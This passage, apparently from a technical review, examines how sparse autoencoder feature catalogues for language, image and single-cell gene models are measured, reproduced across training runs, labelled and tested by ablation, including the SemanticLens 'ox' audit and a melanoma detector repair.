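Zhang and colleagues measured how much such combinations help. They trained SAEs on numerical representations of photographs and looked for features that were active on pictures of tench and inactive on everything else. With a ReLU SAE, the best single feature had an F1 score of 0.446, where 1 is a perfect match. Requiring five features to be active together raised the score to 0.768. For sentences from one-star Yelp reviews, using three features instead of one raised the score only from 0.541 to 0.590.

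The type of SAE also matters. Among ReLU SAEs, 13 of the 15 concepts tested scored best with a combination of features. When TopK SAEs were included, 12 of the 15 scored best overall with a single TopK feature, probably because TopK features compete to be active, which can narrow what each one responds to.

When SAEs were trained on data without any tench, combinations of their features could still partly detect the fish. A concept can therefore be recoverable from a dictionary whose training data contained no examples of it.

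A catalogue can overstate how many concepts it covers if some features only roughly match their labels. For each letter, Zhang and colleagues searched 36 public Gemma 2 2B SAEs for the narrowest feature that was active on at least 70% of the tokens starting with that letter. The feature's activations closely matched the letter in only 5% of cases. The feature for "b" was also active on "getBean" and "listBox", so it seems to detect a "b" somewhere near the start. A catalogue that labels this feature "starts with b" would count the concept as covered even though the feature doesn't match it.

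*Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a stricter procedure for counting, but a lenient threshold. It studies AlphaEarth, which represents places on the Earth's surface as lists of numbers, and defines unique coverage as

$$\mathrm{UCov}_\tau = \left| \left\{ c : \max_j \mathrm{AUC}^{\pm}(z_j; c) \geq \tau \right\} \right|$$

Here $z_j$ is the activation of unit *j*, *c* is a class from a reference list, and τ is the threshold. The ± means that a unit also counts if its activation is reliably low on a class. The measure counts every class that at least one unit distinguishes from the others well enough to meet the threshold.

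At a threshold of 0.60, where guessing gives 0.5, AlphaEarth's own coordinates covered 151 of 159 classes and the SAEs covered between 111 and 146, so training an SAE reduced concept coverage by this measure. But one coordinate can count towards many classes, so a set of polysemantic units can score very well. A high count shows that information about the classes is available, but not that each class has a unit dedicated to it.

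The same procedure has to apply to every set of units. If each unit could count toward only one class, a representation with a few dozen coordinates could never cover 159 classes, and the SAEs would appear better.

### Training the same dictionary twice

Two SAEs trained on the same data can learn different features because each starts from random weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on the same layer of Pythia 160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order.

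A program then paired each feature in one SAE with a feature in the other to maximise the average similarity, once using encoder directions and once using decoder directions. A feature counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Only 42% of features met this standard. For SAEs with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, a much larger model, 30% did.

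By this rule, the two Pythia dictionaries together contain about 51,800 different features, 58% more than either one alone. Some of the unmatched features may be different versions of the same concept, but others have clear labels and no real counterpart. One of these responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 on detection. The feature paired with it in the other dictionary responded to short groups of letters inside longer words.

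Even after nine training runs, Paulo and Belrose found about 35% of features in only one run. If every feature had the same 42% chance of appearing in another run, only about 1.3% would be missing from all eight others (0.58⁸). Some features must therefore reappear much more reliably than others.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found this division in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, where they trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. Many features reappeared in nearly every run, a smaller group reappeared in almost none, and relatively few fell in between. On average, a feature had about a 75% chance of reappearing. They compared only decoder directions, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the 42%.

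The unstable features were less important to the model. Gerasimov and colleagues removed groups of stable features from the reconstruction, and groups of unstable features four times as large because unstable features are active less often. Removing the stable features still did much more damage to both the reconstruction and the model's predictions. The unstable features also had simpler triggers. Their descriptions mentioned substrings (pieces of words) 39% of the time, compared with 11% for stable features.

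These results make the differences between runs less worrying for a general overview. They are less reassuring for an auditor looking for one unusual concept, because a feature that rarely affects predictions may still matter in the few cases where it is active.

Gerasimov and colleagues also built new SAEs from the features that reappeared most reliably across runs. After brief further training, these SAEs reconstructed the activity about as well as ordinary ones, so a catalogue can be more reproducible without being less accurate.

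The figures from Pythia and Llama may overstate the problem for Claude 3 Sonnet. Paulo and Belrose mostly used TopK SAEs, and found that ReLU SAEs with a sparsity penalty, the kind Anthropic trained, agreed more between runs. But agreement fell as dictionaries grew, and Anthropic's are far larger than any Paulo and Belrose tested.

Of the 22 safety-related features in Anthropic's published examples for the 1-million-feature dictionary, 7 have a recognisable counterpart among those listed for the 34-million-feature dictionary and 15 do not. This is only weak evidence that the larger dictionary lacks those 15, because the lists are selections and a feature missing from the second list may still be in the dictionary.

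A dictionary can reconstruct activations well without having learned reproducible features. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with different amounts of data and compared them with SAEs trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, reconstruction was only modestly worse, but just 2% of the features closely matched features in the larger run. With 50 million tokens, 29% did.

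### Broad concepts that disappear and return

These differences have led many researchers to doubt that SAEs find a model's real components. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that dictionaries would differ even if such components existed. They assume that each representation is a sum of a few "atoms" from a very large fixed set. A dictionary too small for all the atoms should then find the most common ones, and larger dictionaries should add rarer ones.

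They prove a version of this. If $p_i$ is the share of inputs that contain atom *i*, and the atoms are in order of frequency, a well-trained dictionary of size *m* recovers atom *i* whenever

$$p_i \geq C \sum_{j=m+1}^{M} p_j$$

*M* is the total number of atoms and *C* is a constant. The sum is the combined frequency of the atoms that would be left out if the dictionary held the *m* most common ones. An atom is safe if it is common enough compared with this sum. The proof also assumes that the dictionary uses the right number of active features per input and that no two atoms always occur together.

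The theorem's guarantee is weak. If the frequency of the *n*-th atom is proportional to $1/n^\alpha$, with α above 1, the guaranteed number of recovered atoms grows like $m^{1-1/\alpha}$, where *m* is the dictionary size. When α is 2, a dictionary 100 times as large is guaranteed to recover only 10 times as many atoms. As α approaches 1, the value in Zipf's law, the guaranteed number barely grows with dictionary size. In simulations, however, SAEs recovered far more atoms than the theorem guarantees.

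Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two embedding models. They trained dictionaries of nine sizes, from 512 to 131,072 features. About 70% of the directions in the dictionaries with 4,096 features had a match in every larger dictionary. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their directions, compared with at most 15% for principal component analysis, an older method of finding directions.

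The overlap of 26% to 59% is similar to what Paulo and Belrose found. They took the differences as evidence against a universal set of features, while Peng and colleagues take the overlap as evidence for one. We can't tell which is right from the numbers alone, because a dictionary made up of some real atoms and some arbitrary mixtures would also produce partial overlap.

The theory makes a more unusual prediction about broad concepts. Suppose a model has atoms for "pet", "dog" and "cat", and every dog and cat is a pet.

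- With one feature to spend on them, the SAE learns a mixture that is active on all pets.
- With two, it learns "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat". No feature is now active on all pets.
- With three, it can learn "pet", "dog" and "cat" separately.

The catalogue would therefore include "pet" at the smallest size, omit it at the middle size, and include it again at the largest. Only the return is new, since the disappearance is ordinary feature splitting.

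The table shows this pattern for a feature that detects the letter "a" at the start of a text. Each number is the share of inputs with the given two letters on which the feature was active.

| Dictionary size | ah | ab | ap | as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

The middle dictionary has separate features for "ab", "ap" and "as", which explains the low numbers. The largest has both these narrow features and a general one for "a". Both broad and narrow concepts were easiest to find in the two largest dictionaries, on average across categories of prefixes, places and species.

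Dictionary size isn't the only cause. The smaller dictionaries were limited to 32 active features per text, and the largest to 128. When Peng and colleagues raised the limit for the smaller ones to 128, the dip disappeared. They conclude that splitting may mostly come from allowing too few active features.

They predict that Anthropic's dictionaries have this problem, which would explain why the directions for places in San Francisco are so similar. If so, a larger dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet might still lack some broad concepts unless it also had a weaker sparsity penalty. They haven't tested this on Claude, or on the layers inside any language model that writes text. Leask and colleagues studied such layers, but mostly with smaller dictionaries, and they didn't check whether broad concepts return at larger sizes.

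### Concepts laid out along curves

Some concepts may not fit into a list of directions, such as days of the week, which form a cycle, or temperatures, which run along a scale. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found that Llama 3.1 8B represents days, years, ages, temperatures and colours along curves or curved surfaces, which they call manifolds, where nearby points have similar meanings. The model also uses this structure, since its predictions changed smoothly when the researchers moved its activity gradually from "Wednesday" to "Thursday".

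A simple example shows how a catalogue can go wrong here. Suppose a model places the seven days evenly around a circle, with Monday on the right and the rest following anticlockwise. An SAE can reconstruct every day exactly with four features pointing right, up, left and down. Tuesday activates "right" with strength 0.62 and "up" with 0.78, but Monday activates "right" more strongly (1) and Wednesday activates "up" more strongly (0.97).

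An explainer given only the strongest examples will label the four features "Monday", "Wednesday", "Thursday and Friday" and "Saturday". Activity coverage is 100%, yet the catalogue has no entry for Tuesday or Sunday.

Another training run might turn the four directions by 45 degrees. The reconstruction would still be perfect, but the labels would be "Tuesday", "Thursday", "Friday" and "Sunday". Each new direction has a similarity of 0.707 to its nearest old ones, so the two dictionaries would match at a threshold of 0.7 even though most of their labels differ.

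Bhalla and colleagues suggest that such choices explain part of the disagreement between runs. Gerasimov and colleagues' results fit this idea. Their unstable features rarely reappeared individually, but as a group they occupied much the same region of activation space in every run.

Real dictionaries have many more features than the four in the example. Bhalla and colleagues found features for individual days in Llama. They also found some features that respond to the last digit of a year and others that carry information about the decade. A catalogue might therefore list the model's representation of 1987 as "years ending in 7" and "the 1980s", without showing that the years form a sequence.

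None of the five kinds of SAE tested represented these concepts compactly. Each concept's curve needed many more features than it has dimensions, and the features overlapped. The catalogue therefore lists pieces of each concept separately, under different labels.

Grouping features by direction doesn't solve this, because neighbouring pieces of a curve can have quite different directions. Bhalla and colleagues instead looked at which features are active together more or less often than expected from how common each is. Features that are rarely active together can also belong to the same group, like those for Monday and Thursday, since no day is both. Their method found groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and one they had not looked for, which tracks how uncertain scientific measurements are. They still call this kind of reconstruction unreliable, because many features respond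 to more than one thing.

Peng and colleagues think curves are compatible with a dictionary of separate features. In their dictionaries, small sets of features could reproduce the curves for dates and colours, and they show that a curve can arise solely from which features tend to be active together. If they are right, an ordinary list of features can contain everything needed to describe a curve, but readers will still miss the curve unless someone groups the right entries.

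### Concepts spread over layers

All three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet cover only the middle layer. Templeton and colleagues believe that large models often build up a concept over several layers, because nothing in training confines a concept to a single layer. They call this cross-layer superposition.

Suppose three successive layers each add a third of the signal for "sarcasm". A catalogue of each layer's output would contain three weak features, any of which might be too faint for an SAE to pick up. The residual stream adds the outputs together, so an SAE trained on it after the third layer can find the full signal. This is one reason Anthropic's team chose the residual stream. An SAE still misses the contributions of any layers that come after the point where it reads the activity.

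Templeton and colleagues have no estimate of how many features Claude 3 Sonnet has, but think they are quite likely orders of magnitude short of finding them all. They expect that finding every feature in every layer with their methods would take much more computing power than training the model did, which they consider impractical. They suggest making sparse autoencoders that take less computing power to run or are better at learning rare features from little data.

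## Testing whether a catalogue says what the model does

The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet include features related to lying. Templeton and colleagues warn against reading too much into this, because knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different. The label on such a feature describes the text that activates it. To learn how the feature affects the model's output, researchers have to change it and observe the result, or estimate its contribution.

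### Measuring what a unit contributes

A language model's weights partly show what a feature does. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) uses a feature's encoder direction to find the tokens that tend to activate it, and its decoder direction to find the tokens it makes more likely to come next. The two lists can differ. Some features have no recognisable tokens in either list and instead affect which parts of the text the model draws on at later positions. An explainer would learn little about these features from activating passages alone.

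Ablation is more direct. To switch off feature *j* of an SAE, researchers encode the layer's activity, set the feature to zero, decode the result and let the model continue from there. The model then works with

$$\hat{x}_{-j} = \hat{x} - f_j(x)\, W^{\mathrm{dec}}_{j}$$

where $\hat{x}$ is the SAE's ordinary reconstruction. The fair comparison is with a run on $\hat{x}$, as in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026). Comparing with the untouched model would count the SAE's reconstruction error as an effect of the feature.

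Relevance scores estimate how much each unit contributed to an output, without intervening on the network. SemanticLens computes them with Concept Relevance Propagation, which it also uses to crop its example images. The method works backwards from the output for one class, dividing that output among the units that produced it. Suppose a network's "ox" score is twice the activation of a horn unit plus the activation of a palm-tree unit. If the activations are 3 and 2, the units contribute 6 and 2, so their relevance is 75% and 25%. One backward pass scores every unit, while ablation takes a separate run for each.

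Ablation and relevance can disagree, because ablation measures whether the output would change without a unit, while relevance measures the unit's share in producing the output. For example, if the network caps the "ox" score at 6, switching off the palm-tree unit doesn't change the score, although the unit may still receive 25% of the relevance.

### Labels from biological databases

*Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (Kendiukhov, 2026) catalogued two models, Geneformer and scGPT, that learn from measurements of gene activity in single cells. The input for each cell is a list of its active genes, much as a text is a list of tokens, and the models learn to predict some genes from others. Biologists already have large databases of which genes work together, so the labels can come from these databases instead of a language model's guesses.

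| | Geneformer | scGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 18 | 12 |
| SAE features per layer | 4,608 | 2,048 |
| Live features, all layers | 82,525 | 24,527 |
| Variance explained, average | 81.7% | 90.2% |
| Live features with a database label | 52.4% | 31.0% |
| Co-activation modules, all layers | 141 | 76 |

To label a feature, Kendiukhov took the 20 genes that activate it most strongly on average and checked whether unusually many belong to the same group in one of five databases. Gene Ontology, KEGG and Reactome list biological processes and pathways. STRING lists interacting proteins. TRRUST lists the target genes of each transcription factor, a protein that increases or decreases the activity of other genes.

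Suppose 100 of 2,000 genes are involved in cell division. Twenty genes picked at random would include one of them on average, and the chance of including six or more is about 3 in 10,000. A feature with six such genes among its top 20 would be a good candidate for the label "cell division". Because the databases contain thousands of groups, some matches will be this strong by chance, so a statistical correction limits the expected share of false matches to 5%.

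One feature in Geneformer's first layer is most active on the genes MKI67, CENPF, TOP2A, CDK1 and AURKB, which are all involved in cell division. Most labels are less clear-cut. A labelled feature matches almost eight groups of genes on average, so giving it a single name means choosing among them.

scGPT's catalogue has higher activity coverage, while Geneformer's has higher unit coverage. The comparison is not quite fair, because the Geneformer SAEs were trained on K562 cells, a human leukaemia cell line, and the scGPT SAEs on immune, kidney and lung cells.

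The share of features that match a label is also hard to interpret without a baseline. *Dissecting and Steering Cell Identity in a Single-Cell Foundation Model* ran a similar analysis on another model, AIDO.Cell. About 64% of that model's SAE features matched a Gene Ontology group, but so did about 34% of its raw activations. If scGPT's neurons matched at a similar rate, the 31% for its SAE features would be no improvement over the neurons themselves.

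An unlabelled feature may be noise, or it may track biology missing from the databases or something that isn't biology. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Features in Single-Cell Foundation Models* found technical signals alongside biological ones in both models, and pathway databases have no entries for technical signals.

### What the feature counts mean

Kendiukhov concludes that Geneformer represents at least 82,525 biological concepts. That number mostly reflects the chosen size of the SAEs. The eighteen SAEs had 4,608 features each, or 82,944 in total, and only 419 were dead. Larger SAEs would probably have given a larger number.

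Across the catalogue's 18 layers, though, only 2–3% of features have a counterpart in the next layer with a cosine similarity above 0.7, so neighbouring layers mostly list different directions. Some of this mismatch must come from SAE training, since even two SAEs trained on the same layer of a language model shared less than half of their features. The same concept can also continue under a new direction. In the three pairs of layers tested, at least 97% of Geneformer's features had a partner in the later layer that was active on the same genes at least eight times as often as chance would predict. This is weak evidence that the concept carries over, because such a partner is easy to find among thousands of candidates.

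To group features within a layer, Kendiukhov used pointwise mutual information:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(i,j) = \log_2 \frac{P(i,j)}{P(i)\,P(j)}$$

*P*(*i*) is the share of gene positions at which feature *i* is active, and *P*(*i*, *j*) is the share at which both features are active. If two features are each active at 1% of positions, they would coincide at 0.01% of positions by chance. If they coincide at 0.08%, the PMI is 3. A clustering program then groups features with many strong links into co-activation modules.

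Geneformer's first layer has six modules: cell cycle and DNA replication, immune signalling, metabolism, translation (making proteins), protein quality control, and cytoskeleton and adhesion. They summarise over 4,500 features in a readable form. Maps based on decoder directions showed no clear structure. The total of 141 modules is a sum over all 18 layers, so the same topic can be counted many times. The total also depends on a setting that controls how finely the program divides the features.

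The modules contain 96% to 99.5% of the live features, including most of the unlabelled ones. Kendiukhov takes this as a sign that most unlabelled features aren't random noise, but admits that with so few modules, an unlabelled feature will almost unavoidably share one with labelled features.

### Switching features off

Kendiukhov then ablated 50 richly labelled features in layer 11 of Geneformer, using 200 cells for each. The test compared how much the model's output scores changed for the genes that fit the feature's label and for all other genes:

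$$\text{specificity} = \frac{|\text{average change at genes that fit the label}|}{|\text{average change at other genes}|}$$

The median score was 2.36, and 30 of the 50 features scored above 2. So the typical feature affected the genes in its label more than twice as much as it affected other genes.

Part of this result follows from the labelling method. A feature gets its label from the genes on which it is most active, and ablation directly changes the model's activity only where the feature is active. Ablation should therefore affect the model's activity on those genes more than on others, even if the feature plays no further part in the model's calculations.

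High ratios can also mislead, because the formula averages the changes before removing their signs. If the scores of half the other genes rise by 1 and the rest fall by 1, the average change is zero and the ratio is infinite. The feature with the highest ratio, 114.5, lowered the scores of its own genes by 0.208, while the average change elsewhere was 0.002. A feature for the mitotic spindle lowered its genes' scores by 2.799, more than 13 times as much, but its ratio was 7.6.

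In scGPT the median was 0.98, which means no specificity. For this test, Kendiukhov replaced every gene's original activity level with 1, so the result may reflect the unnatural input more than the model.

Testing only richly labelled features can also make a catalogue look better than it is. In *Causal circuit tracing reveals distinct computational architectures in single-cell foundation models*, Kendiukhov (2026) ablated features and recorded which features in later layers changed. When the ablated features were chosen for their good labels, 52.4% of the labelled pairs linked this way shared a database term. In two random samples of ablated features, 21.5% and 26.3% did, still well above chance.

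*Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026), also by Kendiukhov, avoids this selection by ablating all 4,065 features in layer 5 that were active often enough to test. Of the 20 features that affected the most later features, 8 (40%) have no label, so dropping unlabelled features from this catalogue would remove them. That share is close to the 46% of all tested features that have no label, so whether a feature has a label doesn't indicate how widely its effects spread.

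The same study ablated related features together. Ablating two features from the same pathway typically had 74% of the sum of their separate effects, and ablating three had 59%. A set that mixed DNA damage with cell division had 56%, so the pattern isn't confined to features with the same label. A joint effect below the sum fits better with a later feature that needs both ablated features, or one that is near zero after the first ablation and can't fall much further, than with the massive redundancy Kendiukhov infers. Redundancy should make the joint effect exceed the sum, because if either of two features is enough to keep a later feature active, ablating one does nothing and ablating both does a lot.

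### The gene-perturbation test

A harder test used experiments in which biologists had turned down one gene at a time in living K562 cells with a technique called CRISPRi. Kendiukhov ran data from 100 of these experiments through Geneformer, using 20 cells for each gene, and recorded which features in layer 11 changed compared with untreated cells. Forty-eight of the genes code for transcription factors with known targets in TRRUST.

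If the features capture regulation, turning down a factor should change features for that factor's targets. At least one feature changed in 92 of the 100 experiments, so the model's activity reflects the disturbance. But only 3 of the 48 factors (6.2%) changed a feature whose top genes matched their known targets, below Kendiukhov's 30% criterion for success.

K562 cells are all of one type, so SAEs trained on them might lack features for regulation in other tissues. Kendiukhov therefore trained new SAEs on a mixture of K562, immune, kidney and lung cells, leaving Geneformer unchanged. With the new SAEs, 5 of the 48 factors passed in layer 11, and fewer passed in the other three layers tested. None of the original three was among the five. If the passes reflected real knowledge of regulation, some of the same factors should have passed both times, so many of the passes in both rounds may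 be due to chance.

Kendiukhov concludes that these models hold organised biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic. On this view, they have learned co-expression, or which genes tend to be active in the same cells. Two genes can be co-expressed because one controls the other, or because a third controls both. Kendiukhov reached a similar conclusion in *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026) from the models' attention weights, which set how much each gene draws on the others. Because the new SAEs helped so little, Kendiukhov attributes the problem to Geneformer rather than to the method.

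That last step is premature. The new SAEs had the same size and sparsity as the old ones and were tested the same way, so any weakness in the size, sparsity or test would have remained. Knowledge of one factor's targets could be spread over many features, none with enough of the targets among its top 20 genes. With 20 cells per experiment, weaker responses would also be easy to miss, and on average only 2.5 features changed at all.

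TRRUST is another weak point because it lists only a fraction of real regulatory relationships. *Causal circuit tracing* checked which pairs of a factor and a target were implied by the links between features. These pairs appeared in TRRUST only 1.12 times as often as expected by chance, but 2.06 times as often as expected in data from ChIP-seq, a technique that records where proteins attach to DNA. The result of 3 out of 48 may therefore understate how much regulatory information the models contain. However, ChIP-seq is a lenient standard, because its data include over a third of all possible pairs and a protein can attach near a gene without controlling it.

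The test also doesn't require Geneformer to predict anything, because the model receives the cell after the gene has been turned down. Results from studies that do test prediction favour Kendiukhov's reading. In *Causal circuit tracing*, the links between features were at most 0.35 percentage points better than a simple baseline at predicting whether a gene's expression would go up or down. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) cites several benchmarks in which such models did not consistently beat simpler methods at predicting the effects of changing a gene.

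Kendiukhov is therefore probably right that the models use little regulatory logic, but the SAE test is weak evidence that they contain none. A stronger test would first show that the method can find regulation where it exists. *Attribution-based diagnostics* uses synthetic data for a related purpose, because the true regulatory network is often unknown in real experiments.

### Auditing the class "ox"

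SemanticLens has been through a different kind of test, in which the catalogue predicts a mistake and researchers try to provoke it. Dreyer and colleagues wrote two lists for the class "ox" in ResNet50v2. One contained valid evidence, such as curved horns and a wide muzzle. The other contained things that often appear near oxen, including the palm trees, Indian people and watermarks that they had found by inspecting unlabelled units. Each unit then got two scores:

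$$a_k^{\text{valid}} = \max_{t \in \text{valid}} a_k(t) \qquad\qquad a_k^{\text{spurious}} = \max_{t \in \text{spurious}} a_k(t)$$

Here $a_k(t)$ is the alignment between unit *k* and text *t*, which SemanticLens also uses for labelling. Dreyer and colleagues kept only units whose relevance for "ox" reached 2.8% on at least one test image. These included units for horns and rough fur, but also for carts, palm trees and Indian people.

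If the model uses the second group, pictures of those things should raise its "ox" score even without an ox. The team generated such pictures and compared their scores with those of real ox photographs using the AUC, which is 1 when the scores separate the two sets perfectly.

The AUC was above 0.98 for pictures with a single spurious concept, so palm trees alone rarely misled the model. It fell to 0.91 for pictures of an Indian person pulling a cart under palm trees, and "ox" was among the model's top five predictions, out of 1,000 classes, for more than half of these pictures. Testing one concept at a time would have made the problem look minor.

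Comparing the ResNet with VGG-16 gives better evidence that the catalogue reflects behaviour. Both networks had relevant units for carts and savanna, but only the ResNet had one for palm trees. When the team replaced the savanna in the generated pictures with palm trees, the ResNet reacted much more strongly than VGG-16, as one would expect from the two catalogues.

The pictures test the concepts rather than the individual units. To show that the palm-tree unit causes the effect, researchers would have to switch it off and see whether the "ox" score falls. An image generator might also add an ox to a picture of a cart when the prompt doesn't mention one, since its training photographs probably contain the same association.

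Dreyer and colleagues extended the first part of the audit to 26 more classes and found that every one relied on some spurious or background concept, such as snow for "shovel" and a child for "screwdriver". This evidence is weaker because they judged units by their highest relevance on any test image, so a single photograph could make a unit count. They also report no generated pictures for these classes.

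The ox audit also suggests a practical way to deal with gaps in coverage. A person can't inspect every unlabelled unit, but can use relevance scores to find the few that matter for a given decision. However, a concept spread thinly over many units may not reach the threshold in any of them. In VGG-16, no unit had a relevance for "ox" above 8.0%, compared with 60.8% in the ResNet, so a fixed cut-off is more likely to miss concepts in VGG-16.

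### Repairing a melanoma detector

Dreyer and colleagues also used SemanticLens to repair a VGG-16 network that separates melanoma from other skin conditions. Dermatologists look for asymmetry, irregular borders, varied colour, large diameter and change over time. The network had units for several of these signs, but also for rulers, blue plasters and reddened skin, none of which should affect the diagnosis. According to the relevance scores, plasters and reddened skin counted strongly towards "other", and rulers slightly more towards "melanoma".

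The team tried two repairs. The first removed the 40 of 512 units in the penultimate layer whose labels named such artefacts, and left the rest of the network unchanged. The second retrained the network after removing photographs with artefacts and pasting artefacts onto others at random, so that the presence of a ruler no longer predicted the diagnosis.

Both repairs raised accuracy on photographs without artefacts, especially for melanomas, where it rose from 71.4% to 72.8%. The team then added rulers, plasters or a red tint to clean photographs. Retraining made the network much less sensitive to these artefacts, but removing the units barely helped. With the red tint, the pruned network's accuracy on non-melanoma cases still fell by over 20%.

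One explanation is redundancy. If ten units respond to rulers and only four have the label "ruler", removing those four leaves six that still respond to rulers. Redundancy may not be the whole explanation, because Dreyer and colleagues had trained this network with a sparsity penalty, which generally reduced redundancy in their other experiments.

Incomplete coverage would have the same result. A unit labelled "irregular streaks" might also respond to the lines on a ruler, and the repair would keep it because its label is medically valid. The repair would also keep any unit with no label. Training a probe to detect rulers from the other 472 units would show how much ruler information remained. If the probe succeeded, that information would still be available to the network, though the network might not use it.

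The red tint may not have tested the red-skin units. Those units counted as evidence for "other", so more red should have made the network predict "other" more often and do better on non-melanoma cases, but it did worse. The tint covered the whole photograph, including the lesion, so it may have changed how the network responded to the lesion's colour, which removing the red-skin units could not have fixed.

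The catalogue was more useful for finding the problem than for fixing it. The team used it to identify the artefacts and locate the training photographs that contained them, which made the retraining possible.

### Tests on other kinds of model

Some models can be checked against more precise outside knowledge than a list of genes. *G4SAINT enables interpretable prediction of RNA G-quadruplex binding proteins* trains an SAE with 10,240 features on ESM2, a language model for proteins. It compares each feature's activity inside and outside the stretches of protein that biologists have marked as binding to RNA. Because the markings cover individual positions, such a comparison can reveal both false alarms and misses, whereas Kendiukhov's labels depend only on each feature's top 20 genes.

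In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz (2026) tested image models with pairs of pictures that differ in exactly one attribute, checking whether the matching features changed in the expected direction. Matching each human concept to a group of features worked better than matching it to a single feature, and dictionaries of moderate size did best. Looking for a single "striped" feature may therefore underestimate how well the dictionary covers stripes. Like the protein study, this tests whether labels fit, not whether the model uses the features.

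A feature shown to affect a language model's output in some contexts may not have the same effect in others. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* asks whether ablating a feature has similar effects across the contexts that activate it. It cites earlier experiments in which pushing a model in a chosen direction had effects that varied by prompt and were sometimes the opposite of what the researchers intended. If a feature raises the score of a word by 2 in half of its contexts and lowers it by 2 in the other half, its average effect is zero, although the model uses it every time. An ablation test that reports only the average would list this feature as unused.
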